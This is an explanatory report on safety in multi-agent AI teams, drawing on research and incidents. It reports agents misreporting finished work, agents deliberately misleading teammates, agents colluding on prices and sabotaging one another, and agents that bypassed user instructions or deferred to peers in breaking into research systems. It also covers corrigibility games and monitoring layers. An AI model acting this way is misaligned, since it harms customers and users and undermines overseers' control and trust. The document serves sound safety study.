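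### Do trained language models keep their gains?

Language models that have not trained together can often form mixed teams without a collapse in score. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points at Hanabi when it played with copies of itself, and o4-mini averaged 11.3 when it did the same. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and one to four copies of o4-mini tended to score in between. This evidence is preliminary. By contrast, when small networks trained in different runs play together, they often score far below what either gets with its own partner.

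Joint training could weaken this advantage by teaching a model habits that suit only one team. *CollabBench* (2026) reports a warning sign in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a household task in which two agents find and fetch objects. When trained by ordinary self-play, the model finished faster but gradually stopped communicating and acted as if it were alone.

The researchers avoided this by using another language model to play partners with different personalities, such as an anxious one that hesitated and sent many messages. They also rewarded helpful and considerate messages. With partner profiles not used in training, the average number of steps fell from 84.5 to 71.6 in one role and from 90.0 to 63.7 in the other. But the training profiles were slight variations on the test profiles, so these partners were fairly familiar. Stronger evidence comes from a test with 15 people,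 who also finished faster with the trained model than with the original.

That model learned to work with many simulated partners, which differs from a team whose members all train together. Chen and colleagues tested their trained agents on unfamiliar tasks, which does not show how those agents would work with unfamiliar partners. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) write in *Large Language Models over Networks* that joint training assumes a fixed team, and that cooperation that transfers to other partners remains an open problem. A direct test would train two teams separately, swap one member between them and measure how much of each team's improvement remains. Replacing the same member with an untrained model, for comparison, would then show whether training had made the agents better partners in general.

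Communication-only teams have a clear practical advantage when an agent has to be replaced. An operator can give the new agent the project's notes and a written description of its job. In a jointly trained team, the new agent may also need to learn conventions that nobody has written down.

### A teammate that learns to mislead

An agent can understand a teammate's message even when the message is false. Blumenkamp and Prorok's *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tests what happens when one member of a trained team starts to pursue its own reward. In the main task, six agents explored a map, and an agent earned a reward for entering any cell that nobody had visited. Once one agent had entered a cell, the others could no longer earn a reward for it.

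The researchers first trained all the agents to raise the sum of their rewards, and the agents learned to send useful messages. They then trained one agent only for its own reward while keeping the other agents' policies frozen. Finally, they let the others resume training with the selfish agent present.

In the second stage, the selfish agent $n$ adjusted its parameters $\theta_n$ along the gradient

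$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j\nabla_{\theta_n}\log\pi_j(a_j\mid\mathbf{z})\,A_n\Big]$$

where $\mathbf{z}$ contains all the agents' observations and $A_n$ measures how much better than expected agent $n$ did. The sum includes the teammates' actions because agent $n$'s messages influence them. Training therefore favoured messages that led teammates to act in ways that benefited agent $n$. DIAL traces errors back through a channel in much the same way to teach a sender to be helpful. Nobody rewarded the selfish agent for lying.

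The table gives the average reward of the cooperative agents. In the second task, agents had to explore one side of a divided map. In the third, 16 agents had to reach assigned places without blocking each other.

| Task | Everyone cooperates | Selfish agent sends messages | Selfish agent stays silent | Others retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring a map | 67.1 | 45.6 | 58.6 | 60.8 |
| Exploring one side | 52.9 | 34.8 | 47.5 | 50.8 |
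| Reaching assigned places | 29.1 | 8.9 | 28.0 | 27.1 |

On the first map, the selfish agent earned 103.7 with messages and 45.5 without them, so most of its advantage came from what it told the others. Its teammates had learned to rely on messages that now harmed them, and they ended up worse off than teams trained without messages, which averaged 63.2.

To interpret the messages, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to reconstruct what a cooperative agent had seen, using only the messages it sent. The reconstructions were fairly accurate for cooperative agents, but the selfish agent's messages misrepresented which cells it had covered. In a version where agents did not compete for the same cells, the selfish agent gained no advantage from its messages.

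Retraining recovered about 70% of the lost reward on the first task and about 90% on the other two. The selfish agent's reward on the first map fell to 32.9. But the other agents needed much more training with the liar present, which a team with fixed policies does not get. Blumenkamp and Prorok did not study the case where both sides keep learning and the liar can look for new ways to mislead, and left it for later work.

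### One liar among four scouts

When agents communicate in ordinary language, a receiver can compare one agent's messages with another's. Anthropic tested whether Claude models do this. A Claude model acting as the listener made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it could not see, such as which of several routes to take. Four scripted scouts reported on overlapping parts of that world, and one lied at a fixed rate. The listener received no warning that a scout might be unreliable.

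Anthropic compared the models with two simple policies. "Trust everyone" averages all reports. "Learn who lies" ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it. For example, suppose two scouts report that a road takes 10 minutes, a third says 40, and another road is known to take 15. The average for the first road is 20 minutes, so "Trust everyone" chooses the 15-minute road. "Learn who lies" discards the third scout's report and correctly chooses the first road.

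As the liar lied more often, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. Newer models generally closed more of the gap between the two simple policies. All of the models could understand the reports, so the differences came from how they handled the contradictions.

The tasks in this test and Blumenkamp and Prorok's differ too much for their scores to show which kind of team is easier to fool. The lying scout was also less dangerous in one respect, because it followed a script instead of learning which lies worked. A more careful liar could tell the truth until an important decision, or lie only about things no other scout could see. If two scouts colluded, the rule could lead the listener to ignore an honest one.

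Communication-only teams have more ways to respond. Without retraining any agent, a developer can warn the listener in its instructions, record which sources have been wrong, or ask for evidence. But a general instruction to be suspicious could make agents dismiss the one teammate with a decisive fact, as already happened in the hidden-profile groups. Anthropic argues that trust should depend on the source and the situation, and notes that human institutions support this with reputations and courts, which agents mostly lack. A reputation also has to be updated, because an agent's behaviour can drift after deployment.

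### When a teammate stops working

A broken teammate may send nothing, and silence can be misleading too. A learned code might use 0 to mean that no enemy is near. If the sender fails and the channel delivers zeros, its teammates will read them as reports that no enemy is near. In the narrow passage, a robot that has learned to let its partner go first may wait forever for one that has broken down. In both cases, the agents won't have learned to respond to failure unless failures occurred in training.

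Blumenkamp and Prorok's silent, selfish agent gives a rough idea of how much a trained team can lose. Its teammates earned 13% less than before on the first map, but only 4% less when reaching assigned places. The agent kept moving and pursuing its own reward, so these figures combine the effects of its silence and its selfishness. An agent that broke down completely could do more damage, for example by blocking a corridor, or less, by leaving cells for others to collect.

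How much performance drops when an agent fails depends mainly on whether another agent can do its job. In Jha and colleagues' number-pooling task, one silent agent makes success almost impossible because no other agent has its number, but in their maze, the remaining agents can still find the exit. Developers could prepare a team for such failures by disabling random members during training. Training with weak partners, like those in Zhang and colleagues' population, is a milder form of the same preparation.

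Language-model agents can ask a quiet teammate whether it is still working, but the reply may be false. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents with email, chat, memory and control of their own virtual machines while twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. One agent, asked to protect a secret, disabled its email program without reliably checking that the secret was gone.

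Some failures produced no report. The agents' software was supposed to wake them every 30 minutes and start scheduled jobs, but jobs often failed to start, and people had to notice and restart them. When an agent woke up and found nothing to do, the software hid its reply, so in the chat it looked the same as an agent that had never woken up. A visible signal at regular intervals would distinguish the two, but it wouldn't show whether the agent's work was correct.

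Both kinds of team can reduce the damage by checking results directly. If the Fermat team lost a helper, the shared database would still show which statements had no proof, and another agent could work on one of them. The team would need a time limit on claimed tasks so that a failed helper did not hold one indefinitely. A replacement that runs the same model may repeat the original mistake, since copies of a model tend to make the same choices in the same situation.

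The structure of the team affects how far a failure spreads. Yuan and colleagues point out that debate needs repeated rounds in which all agents read one another's messages, while a team with a supervisor needs fewer communication links. If a supervised team loses one worker, it loses only that worker's contribution, but losing the supervisor can stop the whole team.

Extra advice may not make up for a missing partner. Yuan and colleagues describe a task with connected parts in which small language models had 50 steps to act or communicate. Two agents succeeded 27% of the time, while a single agent succeeded 3% of the time. The single agent still did worse than the unaided pair when it had unlimited calls to a much stronger model that could see the whole situation.

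## Does good cooperation on the task make a team safe?

A team can do harm even when all its members work properly and tell each other the truth. If several shops' pricing agents share accurate information and agree to charge more, they cooperate well but harm the shops' customers. Developers mostly test the safety of one agent at a time, so they need to know which results also hold for a team.

Some properties of individual agents carry over to the team. If none of ten agents ever deletes a file, neither does the team. A limit on each agent's request rate does not carry over, because ten agents that each stay within 100 requests a second may together send 1,000 and overload a server. Other properties depend on how the agents respond to each other.

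### Agents that would each wait for approval

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) ask whether a group of corrigible agents is also corrigible. They start with one agent that can act immediately, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. If the action goes ahead, the agent and the human both receive its value $u$. Otherwise both receive 0. Only the human knows $u$.

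Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8. Acting immediately is worth 1 on average. If the agent waits, a human who never errs will approve the action if it is good and block it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 5 on average. The agent has a reason to accept oversight because it is uncertain what the action is worth.

Human overseers also make mistakes, and the model includes a parameter $\beta$ that is higher when they make more of them. If the agent's beliefs about $u$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, it prefers to wait exactly when

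$$|\mu|\leq\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

An agent outside this range is so confident that it would rather decide for itself than risk the human's mistake.

In the two-agent example, a firm has two advertising campaigns, each with its own agent, and one manager oversees both. If both campaigns run, they split the budget and the result is worth $0.4u_1+0.6u_2$. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, each with variance 1. With $\beta=1$, the limit is 0.5, so either agent would wait if the other campaign were off. The table lists each agent's expected value, with agent 1's first.

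| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 scraps its campaign** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both wait, agent 1 can raise its expected value from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 then does better by launching too. Neither can gain by changing its choice, so both launch without asking, even though each expects less than if both had waited.

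The reason lies in what each action adds once the other campaign is running. For agent 1, this is

$$z=(0.4u_1+0.6u_2)-u_2=0.4u_1-0.4u_2$$

Under agent 1's beliefs, $z$ has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32, so the limit for waiting falls to 0.16. Under these beliefs, the manager might mistakenly run only the other campaign, and agent 1 can prevent that by launching its own campaign.

If the campaigns' values add up, $z$ equals $u_1$ and the other agent makes no difference. Agrawal and colleagues proved that in this case individually corrigible agents always form a corrigible group. But the result can fail if the campaigns interact even slightly. For example, if running both brings an extra 0.15, an agent that expected 0.4 from its own campaign now expects 0.55, which is above the limit of 0.5.

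These agents have no conflict of interest, since they receive the same payoff from any outcome. They disagree only about what that payoff will be, so a common reward would not fix the problem. It would go away if the manager always chose the best available outcome, because waiting could then never lower an agent's expected value.

The agents in the model choose simultaneously and cannot communicate. Whether messages would help depends on the payoffs. An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues describes two countries' cyber-defence systems that earn 6 each if both wait and 3 each if both act. If only one acts, it earns 4 and the other earns 2. Each system has a higher expected payoff from waiting unless the other is more than two-thirds likely to act, so a believable promise to wait is enough to make waiting the better choice for the other. But in the advertising example, agent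 1 would gain by breaking the same promise.

### When nobody is responsible for the whole

*AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single language-model agents with teams of them on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. Ten of the tasks were consultancy jobs modelled on cases in which US agencies had penalised companies. On all 12 tasks, the teams scored higher on the business goal and lower on ethics than the single agents.

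The gap was large in a task about a bank that wanted to earn more from its loans. On scales from 0 to 1, a single agent running Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while a team running the same model scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. The single agent recognised that the most profitable plan was predatory lending and proposed a financial health programme instead. The team proposed automatically refinancing loans for people in low-income areas, along with a plan to attract less attention from regulators.

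Shen and colleagues trace the difference to how the teams divided the work. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, concentrated on those jobs. In the software tasks, no agent kept track of the ethical goal for the whole system. Some agents did raise concerns, but others ignored their emails or excluded them from later conversations. Something similar happened in the hidden-profile groups, where one agent's decisive fact did not change the group's choice.

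The gap was much smaller with Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. It was also smaller with models from other companies, but those models started from lower ethics scores. A good score for one agent is therefore weak evidence about how a team of such agents will behave, though the result doesn't show that every team behaves worse than its members.

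### Prices that rise without an agreement

Agents can learn to cooperate against someone else's interests without joint training. The best-known early evidence comes from Calvano and colleagues (2020), who studied simulated sellers that learned to set prices by Q-learning, the method Tan's hunters used. Each seller learned separately from its own profit. The sellers could see past prices but could not send messages, yet they learned to keep prices above the competitive level. When the researchers made one seller cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to high prices.

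A small example shows why this works. Two sellers each pay 10 per unit for a product. Every round, 100 customers each buy one unit from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices match. At a price of 14, each seller earns 200 per round. A seller that drops to 13 gets every customer and earns 300. But if its rival responds by charging 10 for one round, the seller gains 100 now but loses 200 later. The rival's price is both a warning and a punishment, so the sellers don't need another way to communicate.

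More sellers make high prices harder to sustain. When eight sellers charge 14, each earns only 50, so a seller who cuts its price gains 250, and the punishment has to last more than five rounds to make the cut unprofitable.

Anthropic ran a similar game with three to eight language-model agents, each told to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still colluded by matching each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board.

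Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, because strong competition also pushes sellers toward one price, close to what they pay for the product. An auditor would need to check the margin above that cost and what happens after a price cut. The experiment does show that closing a private channel is not a reliable safeguard, because the listings board, which the market needed to function, carried all the information the agents needed.

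Language-model sellers can also skip the long period of trial and error that Q-learners need, because their training text covers price wars and cartels. And copies of one model can predict that the others will reason as they do.

### Many copies of one mistake

Similar reasoning can cause problems even when agents are not trying to coordinate. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that checked for an opening 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117.

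Checking frequently is a sensible way for one agent to get its job through, but it fails when every agent does it, and a test with one agent would not reveal this. Something similar happened in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The agents could communicate, yet they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which sharply lowered their rewards.

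Conformity also makes agents more likely to make the same error at once. Suppose each of ten agents has a 5% chance of making a bad investment. If their errors are independent, the chance that five or more make it is about 1 in 16,000. If they are copies that see the same information and always choose alike, all ten make it 5% of the time. The average number of bad investments is the same in both cases, and testing one agent would show a 5% error rate in either.

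Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and come from different developers. It suggests a central forum where agents can agree on shared rules, but notes that this depends on their instructions and on how willing the model is to collaborate. The forum would help with the queue, but it would also give agents in the pricing game another place to fix prices.

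### Three agents with incompatible orders

Good teamwork on a common task does not show how agents will behave when their tasks conflict. In one test, Anthropic asked three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. The agents did not know about each other at first. They had four hours, and Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They sabotaged each other's work with increasingly aggressive programs, and some disguised their programs as another agent's. Each agent was trying to finish an ordinary job that another kept undoing, and none had instructions to compete.

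Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent locked the others out or the agents never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

Those figures record only how the conflict ended, and Mythos agents often locked the others out before making peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action more quickly.

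Agents can also reach a truce without consulting the users who instructed them. In many of the successful runs, the agents removed their harmful programs, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. But in several Mythos 5 runs, they held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. The losers then accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions, even though the choice of language belonged to the users.

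### Did training teach agents to defer?

None of these experiments required joint training, so they don't show whether such training adds a risk of its own. The most discussed evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face during security tests. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack.

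Some agents followed others against their own judgment. One paused because it thought its next step was unauthorised, then continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026) that OpenAI believes subagent training played an important role in teaching agents to defer to each other.

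OpenAI's own explanation, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), is more limited. It attributes the start of the unauthorised communication to generalisation from multi-agent training, in which models could hand work to other agents and exchange information through an official tool. OpenAI believes the models carried this habit over to settings without the tool. This explains why agents began talking, but not why they obeyed. On obedience, OpenAI says that agents did not consistently distrust goals they received from others, but it does not name subagent training as the cause.

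The evidence for even the limited claim is indirect. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents' recorded reasoning showed rare cases in which they improvised ways to communicate during training, and training then reinforced this behaviour. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. This shows that the behaviour got worse during training, but not that practice with the official tool started it.

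Wijk and colleagues add little support. One researcher told them that training in collaboration could explain why agents accepted assignments from others, but investigating this was outside their agreed scope. OpenAI also redacted some details of how it trained the main model. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) warns that a company could edit the evidence before it became public, and that automated analysis may have described the agents too charitably.

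Several other explanations fit the same events:

- **Cheating paid off.** Agents had earned rewards in training for finding unintended shortcuts, and other agents' discoveries were useful shortcuts.
- **Some tasks had no known solution.** No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.
- **Agents rarely gave up.** Those with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board.
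- **They follow instructions in general.** In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, agents also obeyed people who were not their owners. A model that treats any confident request as an instruction may do the same with a request from another agent.

The agents on the board were also not a random sample. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. More than 90% of the 533 active during the main phase of the attack quickly joined it, but because of this selection, that is weaker evidence of extreme deference than it seems. Other agents found the board and refused to take part.

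It is harder to explain by individual reward alone why some agents risked ruining their own task to run experiments whose results would help the others. A member of a trained team might behave this way. However, the agents who recruited them often chose ones with little of their budget left, or told them that they had already lost their chance of a passing score. Agents who thought they had nothing to lose would not have needed much loyalty to help.

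The setting also mattered a great deal. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked the surrounding systems in the same kind of test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. Multi-agent training may have given the agents a tendency to collaborate, but the test conditions largely determined whether they acted on it.

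A developer could settle the question by training one version of a model with the collaboration tool and one without, then placing both among agents that make improper requests. Comparing companies would also help. Anderson notes that UK government testers saw copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinate across test runs, and thinks Anthropic probably uses similar subagent training. Anderson would be less worried if that training explained the coordination than if coordinating were a general strategy that agents learn whenever it helps them succeed.

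### Rewards that teach restraint

Joint training can reduce some of these problems, depending on what the team reward includes. Suppose ten agents share a queue. Each extra request adds 0.02 to the sender's reward but slows the queue, which lowers the reward of all ten agents, including the sender, by 0.005 each. The sender still gains 0.015, so agents with separate rewards overload the queue. Agents with a team reward learn to hold back, because each extra request lowers the team's total by 0.03.

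The same kind of reward would have the opposite effect in the pricing game. If developers trained the sellers on their total profit, high prices would become the goal of training instead of a side effect. A flooded queue hurts only agents in the team, but high prices hurt customers outside it. A team reward teaches agents to take account of their teammates, but not of outsiders unless developers include outsiders' interests in the score.

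Developers can reward restraint explicitly. OpenAI is building training tasks in which models must distrust unauthorised instructions and keep to their original task when peers try to persuade them otherwise. It is also expanding its use of graders that reward an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. CoSIR's rewards for true and supported statements are a small-scale example of how to reward honest reporting. Agrawal and colleagues suggest rewarding agents for coordinating to wait, or designing tasks so that the value of each agent's action depends little on what the others do.

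The conflicting-orders test could also become a training task. A team would score well if its members noticed the conflict, stopped, repaired any damage and told their users. The reward should not count every truce as a success, because that would also reinforce private contests like the one over programming languages. Mythos 5's results show that a language model can learn to reach truces reliably, but they don't show which part of its training was responsible.

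The evidence is clearer that a change in training can remove bad conduct. According to Anderson, Anthropic trained Claude on business tasks and taught it to resist hostile agents. Claude then lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing businesses. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8. The cartels followed training meant to make the model harder to exploit, so the danger is not specific to cooperative training.

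Anderson sees a difficult balance, because agents that resist pressure from peers may also hold on to their goals too firmly and become harder for people to correct. A grader that penalises visible collusion may not help if collusion still earns a high reward, because agents then have a reason to hide it. Messages that people cannot read would make collusion easier to hide.

### What to test, and when to test again

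Testing a single agent is still worthwhile. Such tests can show whether it has a skill, refuses a harmful request, reports its own work honestly and stops when told. They also take few enough resources to repeat thousands of times. If an agent fails one, the developer has found a problem without having to build a team.

Scripted partners let such tests cover more situations. Anthropic's lying scout and the automated requests in Yadav and colleagues' game both showed how one agent responds to a particular kind of teammate. But a script does not respond as a real teammate would, so these tests can miss behavior that depends on agents reacting to each other. Sabotage escalated in the conflict test because the agents kept reacting to each other, and prices stay high only if sellers respond to each other's price cuts.

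Developers therefore need to test the whole team for outcomes that no single agent produces, such as prices, the load on shared systems and what happens when one member raises a concern. They should also check whether the team stops when a person tells it to, including when the order reaches only some of its members. Such tests are still rare. Apart from some basic capability tests for Anthropic's Opus 5, Anderson found only one multi-agent evaluation in the system cards that companies publish with their models.

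A whole-team result applies to the team that took the test. The experiments suggest which changes call for a new one:

| Change | Why the old result may not hold |
|---|---|
| A new model, or a replacement for one member | Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5 agents ended the same conflict very differently (Anthropic) |
| A new channel, including any shared place where agents can write | With a private channel, sellers moved from matching prices to explicit agreements (Anthropic) |
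| New instructions or surrounding software | The rate of attacks on surrounding systems could change more than a hundredfold (OpenAI) |
| More agents | Behaviour that is harmless in one agent can overload a shared system (Anthropic) |
| Harder or conflicting tasks | Agents with unsolved tasks dominated the message board (OpenAI) |

Changes that leave the agents unable to affect each other need less attention. If each agent works on its own files, shares no channel with the others and submits results to an independent checker, single-agent tests cover most of what can go wrong. A developer should verify that the agents are separated, since OpenAI's agents were supposed to be.

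There are too many possible teams to test them all. Five models can form 70 different teams of four if a team can include the same model more than once, and varying roles or instructions adds more. Rare failures are also hard to rule out. If 120 runs produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.5%, at 95% confidence. If each run took as long as the thousand-agent Fermat project, doing 120 of them one after another would take more than four months.

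Large teams therefore need supervision while they work, whatever their test results. The Fermat team's developers gave each agent its own sandbox without internet access and routed all contact with the shared database and repository through one gateway. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and a separate monitor reviewed the whole team's actions. Martin explains that no single layer of defence is enough to contain a team of agents.
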